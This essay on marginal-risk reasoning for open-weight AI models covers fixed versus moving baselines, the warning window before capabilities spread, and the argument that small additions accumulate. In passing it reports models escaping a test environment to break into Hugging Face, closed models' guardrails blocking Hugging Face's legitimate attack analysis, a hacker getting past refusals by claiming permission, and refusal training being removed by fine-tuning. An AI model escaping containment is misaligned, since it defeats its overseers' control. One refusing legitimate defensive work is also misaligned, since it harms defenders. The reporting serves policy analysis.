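# Marginal-Risk Reasoning and the Lag Between Closed and Open-Weight AI Models

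## Marginal risk, open weights and warning time

Marginal-risk reasoning means judging an AI model by the danger it adds to a world that already contains other tools, rather than by all the harm people could do with it. It matters most for models that anyone can download. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.AI, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users, whose browsers still contained the flaws that the fixes revealed. If a second company now finishes a model with the same skill, may it publish that model too, on the ground that this changes almost nothing because attackers can already use GLM-5.3?

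The answer depends on what the company compares its model with, and on whether a general habit of answering "yes" makes the next dangerous skill downloadable sooner.

### What a download changes

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to a request. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and controls access, usually through a website or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests). Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, even though people often call open-weight models open source.

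Open weights let a hospital or bank run a model on its own machines without sending confidential data to the developer. They also let researchers study the model's internals and small teams adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. The same freedom makes misuse harder to prevent, because most safeguards (measures that limit misuse or theft of a model) depend on someone controlling access. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, block suspicious ones, ban users, repair a weakness after an incident, or withdraw the model altogether. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this to copies that other people run on their own computers.

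The main safeguard that comes with open weights is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI itself, reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can get the model to write them. Techniques meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have also proved fragile. Researchers have broken leading ones by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Not every misuser needs the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else.

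Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better because users can't reactivate what the model never learned, although they can still supply the missing information in a request. People also get around the safeguards on closed models with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, which can weaken refusals. But the developer of a closed model can respond when this happens.

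Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. A hosting site can delete the files, but people who already have them can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Legal takedown orders may have somewhat more effect on very large models, which tend to run in commercial data centres. Still, a mistaken release is harder to correct than a mistaken delay, because a developer can release the weights later but cannot recall them once they are out.

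### Added to what?

Absolute risk is the total risk, regardless of what else is already available. Marginal risk is the difference a model makes to risk compared with a specified baseline state of the world. If R(B) is the expected harm when people have the tools in baseline B, the marginal risk of model m is R(B + m) − R(B). The same model's marginal risk can therefore differ from one baseline to another.

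People estimate marginal risk because total risk is so hard to estimate. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, that catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, which leaves little data. Comparing two tools on the same task is much easier. They describe several baselines a developer might choose: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

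The important question here is whether the baseline changes over time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The pre-AI baseline is a fixed baseline because it refers to a past date or to non-AI tools, which new releases do not alter. The post-AI baseline is a moving baseline, which rises with each more capable release. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they referred to.

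An invented test shows how much hangs on this. A hundred people with no hacking experience try to break into a simulated company network.

| Tools available | People who succeed |
| --- | --- |
| Technology of 2023 | 4 |
| Last month's best open-weight model | 45 |
| The new model | 47 |

The new model adds 43 break-ins per hundred attempts compared with the fixed 2023 baseline, which looks alarming, but only 2 compared with last month's best open-weight model, which looks harmless. The developer could truthfully put either number in its safety report. The 2 is an estimate of what this developer could prevent by withholding its model while every other model stays online. The 43 is an estimate of how much the tools now in circulation, including this one, have raised the danger since 2023. Neither is the absolute risk, which also depends on how many people will try and how much damage a success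 does.

Once the developer publishes the new model, the next developer starts from a baseline of 47. Each release raises the baseline for the next, and nothing lowers it.

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, examined whether the government should restrict open weights. In its *Background* chapter, NTIA defined marginal risk as the risk that widely available weights add compared with closed models or other technologies. The agency then counted a risk only if it was greater with open weights than without them, greater than the risk from smaller models and non-AI tools such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. The baseline for the last test moves as developers release more open models. NTIA chose it because restrictions work best on weights that nobody has published yet. But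 the agency added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. It used the comparison to avoid singling out open models for unduly strict rules, while still wanting someone to manage the risk that all models share.

### The warning window

Timing also matters because dangerous capabilities have usually appeared in closed models first. The warning window is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open-weight one. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, describes this gap as "a preparation time" for defenders in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In July 2026, it estimated the gap for those skills at four to seven months.

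During those months, defenders with access to the strongest closed models can look for and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use the same abilities without safeguards. Other defenses don't require AI. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, prepare vaccine production, train the operators of power grids, and plan how to recover from a large attack, though some of these measures take far longer than seven months.

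The idea grew out of work on the economics of AI. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what happens when developers need less data to train a system of a given quality. They described an access effect, in which more actors can reach any given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which actors who already have a lot of data reach higher levels than before. They argued that whether wider access leads to more misuse overall depends on how much defences improve at the same time.

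Three years later, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) made what appears to be the earliest clear statement of the lag as preparation time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, they applied the same two effects to compute, the processing power used in training. They wrote performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training compute. Better chips and better algorithms raise f over time, so the same money buys more performance and the same performance costs less. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

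Suppose a dangerous capability appears once performance passes some level. The biggest spender reaches that level first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and eventually an individual, by which time the biggest spender has moved further ahead. Pilz and colleagues called the interval between discovery and spread to malicious actors a "critical period" for building up society's defences, through regulation or technical protection. In their basic model everyone has to train their own system, but they noted that a developer could end this period early by publishing the weights, which spares others the training cost and spreads the capability immediately and irreversibly.

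Others soon developed this idea. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued for reducing the harm from a given level of diffusion, since diffusion becomes harder to control as the number of developers grows. NTIA proposed auditing certain closed models, partly because the most capable of them can be a "leading indicator" of what open-weight models will later do. The same year, TIME reported in its coverage of an Epoch AI study that the lag gives policymakers and AI companies time to assess new capabilities.

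AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives the fullest account of how to use this window, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner was responding to proposals to keep dangerous models out of malicious hands indefinitely. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best model at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Frontier models stay expensive to build, so governments can hope to monitor them, but a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so restrictions on it must become ever more invasive to have any effect. Toner concludes that society should use the delay to prepare, and could lengthen it by holding back wide availability for a while or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier so that work can start sooner.

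Neither guarantees enough time. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard. A new technique could also make already downloaded models much better at hacking, with hardly any warning. Warning time also helps only if somebody notices that it has begun, and Pilz and colleagues warned that developers may miss a dangerous capability in testing and learn of it only after wide release.

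Developers can also create a shorter period of warning by releasing a model in stages. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through an API, and later published the weights.

The window also shows why it matters which models a moving baseline includes. Once an open-weight model with a given capability is online, the window for that capability has closed, and a second release doesn't affect it. But the window can still be open when only closed models have the capability. Suppose a closed model could help 60 of the hundred novices break in, but its developer's refusals and account bans hold the number to 10. If a rival developer counts the closed model at 60, its own open-weight model, also at 60, appears to add nothing. Compared with the help people can actually get, the open-weight model adds 50, and its release ends the warning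 window.

### Thresholds and the main positions

Companies make these judgements within safety frameworks, published policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or further development until its mitigations suffice. Even the developer has difficulty telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while unsure whether the model needed them. The developer of an open-weight model also has to consider what a skilled team could get the model to do after removing its safeguards, so Tse and colleagues argue that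 an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. Some frameworks write the moving baseline into their rules by letting the company relax its safeguards when a rival releases a similar model without them.

Defenders of marginal-risk reasoning, including Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in their comment to NTIA, argue that policymakers should judge open-weight models by the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technologies such as search engines. Its harshest critics see it as "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems", in the words of the 2026 forum post *marginal risk is bs*. Alaga and Chen accept the comparison but want developers to state their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in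 general but object to using competitors' models as the baseline without much closer scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to lower their safeguards after a less careful rival's release, provided the extra risk is small and they acknowledge it publicly. Toner expects dangerous capabilities to spread eventually, whatever any one developer decides, and would therefore put most of the effort into using the warning window.

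## The case for judging a model by what it adds

In 2023, several research groups warned that people could use downloadable models to write scam emails, spread propaganda or make biological weapons. They usually showed that a model could produce something harmful, but rarely that a criminal would have been less successful without it. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) called the marginal risk of open models, relative to closed models or older technology, "the critical question" and judged the evidence on it "quite limited".

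The following February, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that question into a procedure adapted from threat modelling, the computer-security practice of working out who might attack a system, how, and what obstacles they would face. Most of the paper's authors were academics, though some worked at Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which have a stake in open software or open models. In the Stanford HAI interview *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World* (2025), Bommasani credits this work with informing NTIA's 2024 report and shaping the US approach to open models.

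### Six steps, applied to biological weapons

The procedure has six steps, which an analyst repeats for each kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues tried it on seven existing studies, including a 2023 paper in which Gopal and colleagues asked whether releasing the weights of future language models would give many people access to pandemic viruses.

| Step | What the analyst should establish | What Kapoor and colleagues found in the bioweapons study |
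| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how | A clear threat: people without training obtain and create a pathogen that causes a pandemic |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm could happen without open-weight models | No account of how a lone attacker would proceed without them |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stops such attacks, and how well | Some obstacles, such as the small number of researchers able to assemble an influenza virus, but nothing on controls over raw materials or DNA synthesisers |
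| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What open-weight models add, given steps 2 and 3 | No comparison with the internet, or with closed models whose safeguards users have defeated |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new defences could absorb the addition | Proposals for legal liability and insurance, without evidence that they would work |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | No analysis of how future abilities, or information already online, would change it |

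Steps 2 and 3 matter because a model adds risk only if it helps attackers overcome whatever was holding them back. A model that repeats Wikipedia's facts about a virus duplicates an existing risk. Even a model that provides more information than Wikipedia may not help much if the attacker's problem is getting materials or learning to work in a laboratory. A model can write a convincing, personalized phishing email for almost nothing, but the email still has to get past spam filters, which can catch a scam whether a person or a machine wrote it. For propaganda, Kapoor and colleagues thought maintaining fake accounts and evading moderators probably costs more than writing the posts.

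Kapoor and colleagues found the analysis of marginal risk incomplete in six of the seven studies. The exception was a 2023 study of child sexual abuse images by Thiel and colleagues, who found that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They also showed that most of the generated images came from Stable Diffusion, a family of downloadable image models, and explained how a surge of them would burden the police. Marginal-risk analysis can count against open models as well as for them. For fake sexual images of real people, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models "considerable". Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open model fine-tuned for the purpose lets people with no skill make them on a laptop.

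Kapoor and colleagues said the six studies were insufficient to show that open models add risk, though not necessarily flawed. Because the studies are incomplete, they also don't show that open models add no risk.

The paper's low rating for the marginal risk of automated vulnerability detection (using software to find security flaws) also needs a new assessment. The paper rated the risk as low because attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the authors knew of no criminal who had succeeded with an open one. It stated its assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. The rating dates from the time of Llama 2, and an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, can now turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

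Bommasani treated the answers as provisional. In Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* (October 2024), he described "incredibly comprehensive evidence" of marginal risk for sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. He cited an estimate that the volume of child abuse material online had grown about tenfold in a year or so, leaving police unsure which images showed real children in need of rescue. For voice-cloning scams, he saw growing evidence and open questions about existing defences. For biological weapons, studies by OpenAI, the research organisation RAND and the UK's AI institute had generally found no statistically significant advantage over tools such as search engines, but he noted that newer models had just come out. Those studies did not cover the models of 2026, and a non-significant result can also mean that a study was too small to detect the effect.

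### Why compare at all?

Because absolute risk is hard to measure, it helps to compare models instead. Suppose the expected harm from a type of attack is N × s × D, where N is the number of attempts, s is the share that succeed and D is the damage from each success. An experiment can estimate s but not N or D. In the invented test above, s was 0.45 with last month's open-weight model and 0.47 with the new one. If both models had scored 0.45, not knowing N and D would hardly matter, because the difference in expected harm would be zero whatever their values. Comparison is therefore most useful when two models are nearly equal.

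It's less useful when the difference is small but N × D may be enormous, because a 2-point rise in the success rate of a catastrophic attack could still be intolerable. A test with a hundred volunteers also can't show whether an easier or cheaper model would lead more people to try.

Judging a model by what it adds narrows the measurement problem, but Bommasani's reasons why misuse is hard to measure still apply. Researchers are poor at imagining what a malicious person would do. Marginal risk also depends on the attacker, because an open model may add little for a government that can build its own and a lot for a small gang. When harm occurs, investigators often can't tell whether anyone used AI. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult".

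Another argument is that almost any useful technology would fail a test that counted only its harms. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, give examples in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

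Encryption helped some criminals, so a rule based only on this fact would have kept it off the market. A comparison would at least have included how much harder encryption made police work and what everybody else would lose without it. But the history doesn't prove that restriction is always a mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that terrorism after the invention of dynamite led the US to accept much wider government surveillance.

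The most practical argument is that if a government bans a model that is already online, law-abiding users give it up while criminals keep their copies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng making this point about an American ban, and answers that opponents of gun control use the same argument. The analogy has some force, because a law can reduce harm without stopping every criminal. But people can copy weights endlessly for free, which weakens the analogy.

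Losing access to open-weight models would hurt some users. According to CEPA's *AI Confusion*, nearly 200 startups told the US administration that Chinese open-weight models had become critical to small developers who can't afford the leading closed ones. Suhail Doshi, from the startup Particle, predicted that losing these models would kill hundreds of companies at once. The startups have an interest in saying so, but any that have built products on these models do depend on them.

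In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues described benefits of open weights beyond the privacy and adaptability of running a model oneself. Open weights let more people, not just a few companies, decide what a model should and shouldn't say. They also let scientists repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Some research needs a model without safety filters, such as a 2022 project that simulated online behavior, including toxic speech. And a flaw in one model does less damage if fewer applications depend on it. Kapoor and colleagues compared flaws in a widely used model to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws in common processors that put a vast number of computers at risk.

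They acknowledged that some research requires training data as well as weights, that open models don't reduce concentration in the chip industry, and that the economic benefits were "largely undocumented".

If the second release adds little for attackers because they already have an equally good model, it may add little for hospitals and startups for the same reason. A defender of the release has to reply that honest users gain from things that matter less to criminals, such as a permissive licence, a supplier in a country they trust, or competition that keeps prices down. That's plausible, though low prices can attract criminals too, so the developer should estimate the added benefit as carefully as the added risk.

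### Openness as the default

Ben Brooks goes further than asking for a comparison. He is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and previously led public policy at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he objects to what he sees as an emerging habit among American companies of publishing weights only for models that trail their best closed ones. That habit forces everyone who needs the strongest AI to rent it from a handful of firms, which he calls "digital feudalism".

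Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Such measures include bank controls on suspicious payments, repairs to software flaws, and checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. He wants regulators to consider how confident they are in an estimate of harm, as well as how likely and severe the harm would be, so a frightening but speculative forecast would not be enough to justify a restriction. He cites more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama as evidence of what openness produces.

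He wants open models at the frontier, where there may be no equally capable open model to compare them with, so his argument doesn't depend on a new model matching an earlier one. If necessary, he would require developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes and document why they decided to publish.

The argument is weakest on timing. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". For hacking, that was no longer true by the summer of 2026. This doesn't necessarily defeat his rule, which allows for new evidence, but waiting for proof is risky with open weights. If the proof is an attack carried out with a published model, the developer can no longer withdraw that model. His position therefore depends on the pre-release tests he accepts, which would have to count as strong enough evidence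 to stop a release.

### After Mythos

The argument changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model that had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox. Anthropic gave a small group of partners access so they could fix important software first. Some commentators concluded that nobody should ever publish an open-weight equivalent.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He pointed out that similar warnings had greeted GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both scares had passed. He also doubted that everyone who could download such a model could run it. He roughly guessed that running a model of that size would take about a hundred high-end chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He thought it unwise to depend on one private company to judge the security of the world's infrastructure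 when researchers could study strong open models for themselves.

Lambert called the risk to computer systems far more tangible than the earlier fears, and conceded that publishing text models above some level of hacking ability might be "morally grey". He also called the 6 to 18 months that open models usually take to catch up "a total blessing". This defence of open weights relies on the warning window, and AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking skills suggests that window has since become shorter in that area.

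In June, the Australian cybersecurity analyst Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January, was competitive on structured security tasks with closed models released only one or two months earlier. Uren also argued that the refusals and monitoring on closed models offer little protection, because the same request can come from a criminal or from a professional testing a client's network. In the case he cites, a low-skilled hacker got past these safeguards by claiming to have permission.

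Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He concluded that governments should spend less effort on requiring strong guardrails for frontier models or banning their export, and more on securing public and private computer systems. He also thought they should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer.

His evidence supports part of this, showing that guardrails on closed models sometimes fail and that open models were close behind on routine tasks. But Uren acknowledged that Kimi was weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill that made Mythos alarming, so his claim that the debate was moot was partly a forecast. GLM-5.3 has since confirmed some of that forecast, though turning a published fix into an attack is easier than finding an unknown flaw. His desktop scenario is also hard to reconcile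 with Lambert's hundred chips. Falling costs may eventually make it realistic, but until then the expense of running a model still limits who can misuse it.

Governments can combine restriction with hardening. Delaying a release, as Toner suggested, gives defenders time for repairs, so a restriction can be worthwhile even if it doesn't hold permanently.

Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this. In their May essay they argued that keeping AI from spreading is harder than controlling nuclear weapons, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Strict enforcement would require restrictions on open weights, and perhaps on paid access to closed models, that would have to tighten as the technology spread. A single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the system. They would instead invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks, by testing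 the security of schools, hospitals and power grids, rewarding people who report flaws, and screening DNA orders. But they grant that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run", and that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

They also admit that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government has done little of this so far. The argument for relying on society to adapt is much less persuasive if that work isn't done. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) partly blames the focus on access, warning that it could draw money and political attention away from better defences while concentrating power in a few companies and agencies.

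By July, the US government was considering action against Chinese AI companies. More than 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights, as SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) reported. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, the companies compare open weights to open-source software and appeal to competition and to users' control over the technology they rely on. Many of the signatories sell the chips, computers or cloud services that people use to run open-weight models.

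*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) gives a better example of defensive value. During a hacking test, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the models' guardrails blocked the work because it involved real attack code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.AI without that restriction, on its own machines. The analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events and took hours instead of the usual days.

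### Informing a decision, or settling it

These writers are often grouped together, but they make two different claims. The modest one is that decisions about a model should take into account how it compares with existing tools. The stronger one is that a model should be released if an equally capable one is already available.

Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors make the modest claim. They say their procedure "is not a complete framework for making release decisions", because it can't weigh benefits against risks and doesn't cover unforeseen dangers. Their usual baseline also differs from the one a company uses when it points to a rival. In steps 2 and 3, the analyst assesses the risks and defences that exist without open-weight models. Against that baseline, a second dangerous open model doesn't count as harmless just because the first exists, since the analyst is assessing both. The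 co-authors allow other baselines, but they never say that matching an existing open model is enough.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) likewise recommend studying what AI adds compared with tools such as search engines. They expect the results to "help inform decisions" about whether and how to release a model. They also ask for early-warning systems and for strong evidence before governments adopt far-reaching laws.

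Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks relative to existing computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes this argument critically. His condition places the burden of proof on those who want new regulation, so it would favour releasing a model even where no equivalent exists, because nobody has measured the difference yet. Since that difference is hard to measure, the condition could postpone regulation indefinitely.

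Uren comes closest to the stronger claim, since he treats the availability of open models as a reason to stop arguing over access to closed ones. However, he was discussing government policy towards frontier models, not giving other developers a general justification for publishing. In July he opposed an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models, while warning that these models become far more dangerous as their abilities grow, because someone will remove their safeguards. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* also leans towards the stronger claim when it asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or merely determines who can use it easily. That is a good question about a model already online, but for weights that no one has published yet, who can use the capability easily may be most of what matters.

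The stronger claim needs more than equal test scores. People must be able to use the existing model as freely as the new one, which they can't do if the existing model is closed and well guarded, and the new release must not make misuse cheaper or more common. It must also be reasonable to judge each release separately, which critics worried about accumulation deny. None of these defenders shows that all these conditions hold. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore argue for defences that work whoever has the models, and leave open whether any particular developer should publish the next one.

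## The case that small additions accumulate

Critics of the moving baseline object that when developers judge each release separately, nobody is accountable for the total risk. Many small increases can add up to a risk that society would have refused if it had come all at once.

Alaga and Chen made this argument in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, which they presented at a 2025 workshop on AI governance. They warn that if developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each new model may appear "incrementally safe" while the models together become unacceptably dangerous. They recommend that developers state their baseline and be more open about the factors that drive risk, which would help outsiders add up the increases in risk. Their remaining recommendation is that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it is unacceptably high. Open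 weights make this hard to carry out. Once open-weight models have pushed the combined risk too high, nobody can withdraw them, so the main remaining option is to strengthen society's defences, which takes time.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment by experts from many countries, calls this build-up a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of the frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. It advises companies and regulators to set a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring how much a new model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) still listed as an unsolved problem how to measure risk in a way that captures accumulation across the whole industry.

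### Seven permitted steps

Suppose testers score models on a scale of hacking ability. The best open-weight model scores 60, and freely available models would do unacceptable harm above 80. Developers may publish any model that scores at most 3 points above the best open-weight model already online.

| Release | New model's score | Points above the previous best | Points above the starting level |
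| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 66 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 69 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 72 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 75 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 78 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 81 | 3 | 21 |

Each developer can truthfully report adding 3 points. Six releases bring open models to 78, and the seventh, which also adds 3 points, takes them past the danger line. The rule never requires a developer to stop, because it doesn't take into account where the line is.

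An absolute limit of 80 would allow the first six models and block the seventh. The seventh model's developer might correctly object that six rivals had been allowed to take the same step, but by then only 2 points remained below the limit.

A limit measured from a fixed baseline can also cap total risk. If the technology of 2023 scores 40 on this scale, a rule that no open model may exceed the 2023 level by more than 40 points is the same as the limit of 80. So the critics' argument allows for measuring added risk, provided that the baseline stays fixed and someone limits the total.

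Whether a rule states the permitted step as a percentage or in absolute terms also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours thresholds based on added risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but insists on stating the increase in absolute terms, because the same percentage can mean very different numbers of victims. A 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. On the invented scale, a rule allowing each model to score 5% more than the last would begin with a step of 3 points, but the steps would grow, and the sixth release would already reach 80.4.

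*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce exponential growth in risk. Under a percentage rule, the scores would grow exponentially even if developers released models at a steady pace. Under a fixed 3-point allowance, growth would speed up only if the number of releases a year kept rising, as the paper suggests it is. The paper rejects using this baseline at all for open-weight models, calling it "a slippery slope", because nobody can take back an earlier release that turns out to have been a mistake.

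Comparing new products with existing ones doesn't have to push risk upwards. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites it as related to marginal-risk reasoning. But GAMAB allows no increase in risk, so if one railway becomes safer, the next has to match it. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new open-weight model adds to those already available. Risk ratchets upwards when developers can add a little more with each release and nobody can reverse those releases.

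### Smaller steps, more developers

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila, wrote *marginal risk is bs* for his newsletter, The Real AI. He also founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence, so he opposes much more than marginal-risk reasoning. Still, two of his objections apply to anyone who limits the size of each step.

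A developer can comply with a limit on the size of each jump in capability by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. Suppose a company has a model that scores 69 when the best open-weight model scores 60, and the rule forbids a jump of 9 points. The company can comply with almost no delay by publishing weaker versions at 63 and 66 and then the full model at 69, all within a few weeks.

Small steps have one advantage that Krueger doesn't discuss. If the version at 63 leads to a wave of attacks, other developers can see this before anyone publishes a model at 69. This helps only if enough time passes between steps for the attacks to happen and for investigators to trace them. Krueger suggests that a lone developer could be given an allowed rate of increase, though he hadn't seen anyone propose this. With an allowance of 6 points a year, open models would take more than three years to get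 from 60 to 80, however small the steps.

His second objection is that risk accumulates faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. In the invented example, a single developer publishing every six months makes its seventh release after three and a half years. Three developers who each publish every six months, evenly spaced and each starting from the latest model, reach the seventh release in 14 months, even though none of them has sped up or taken a bigger step. A yearly allowance would therefore have to cover all developers together, because ten companies with separate allowances of 6 points could add 60 points a year.

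Adding developers doesn't always have this effect. If all three publish on the same day, each comparing its model with the same baseline of 60, the best open-weight model rises to 63, not 69. Capability gains add up only when developers release one after another, each improving on the last. Krueger's sum fits risks that each company creates independently, and so does his main analogy, in which two laboratories work on dangerous viruses with poor security. If each has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, the risk over a year is about 11% with one laboratory and about 21% with two. The second laboratory nearly doubles the danger, so it can hardly excuse itself by pointing to the first.

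An attacker needs only one download of a model with a given hacking skill, although another copy can still add to misuse in some circumstances. The laboratory analogy is therefore strongest for accidents and for AI systems that escape human control, and weaker for deliberate misuse of models already online.

One commenter told Krueger that people who build advanced AI justify it by their belief that their involvement improves the odds of a good future, not by saying that they add little risk. Krueger replied that he was criticising the institutionalisation of marginal risk as a concept, not particular people's reasons for their work. His reply holds up for safety frameworks, since some of them contain marginal-risk clauses. But those clauses mostly determine how strong a company's safeguards must be, which is a narrower question than whether to build dangerous AI at all.

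### When one company defects

Safety standards can also fall suddenly. In their policy brief, Williams and colleagues distinguish a gradual "boiling frog" dynamic from a "race to the bottom". In the gradual version, several companies weaken their safeguards a little, each reasonably judging that it adds only a small risk, and the total risk grows without anyone noticing. A race begins when one company abandons a safety norm and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business. They argue that measuring risk against competitors "effectively enables the least responsible actor to set the industry baseline".

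Imagine five companies whose safeguards each stop 90 of every 100 harmful requests. One cuts costs, and its safeguards now stop only 60. If the other four may match the weakest, each could go from letting through 10 harmful requests per 100 to letting through 40 within weeks. A limit on the size of each reduction would have prevented this sudden drop, but not a series of small reductions that added up to the same amount. A regulator who wants to prevent both needs to track the total change as well as the individual ones.

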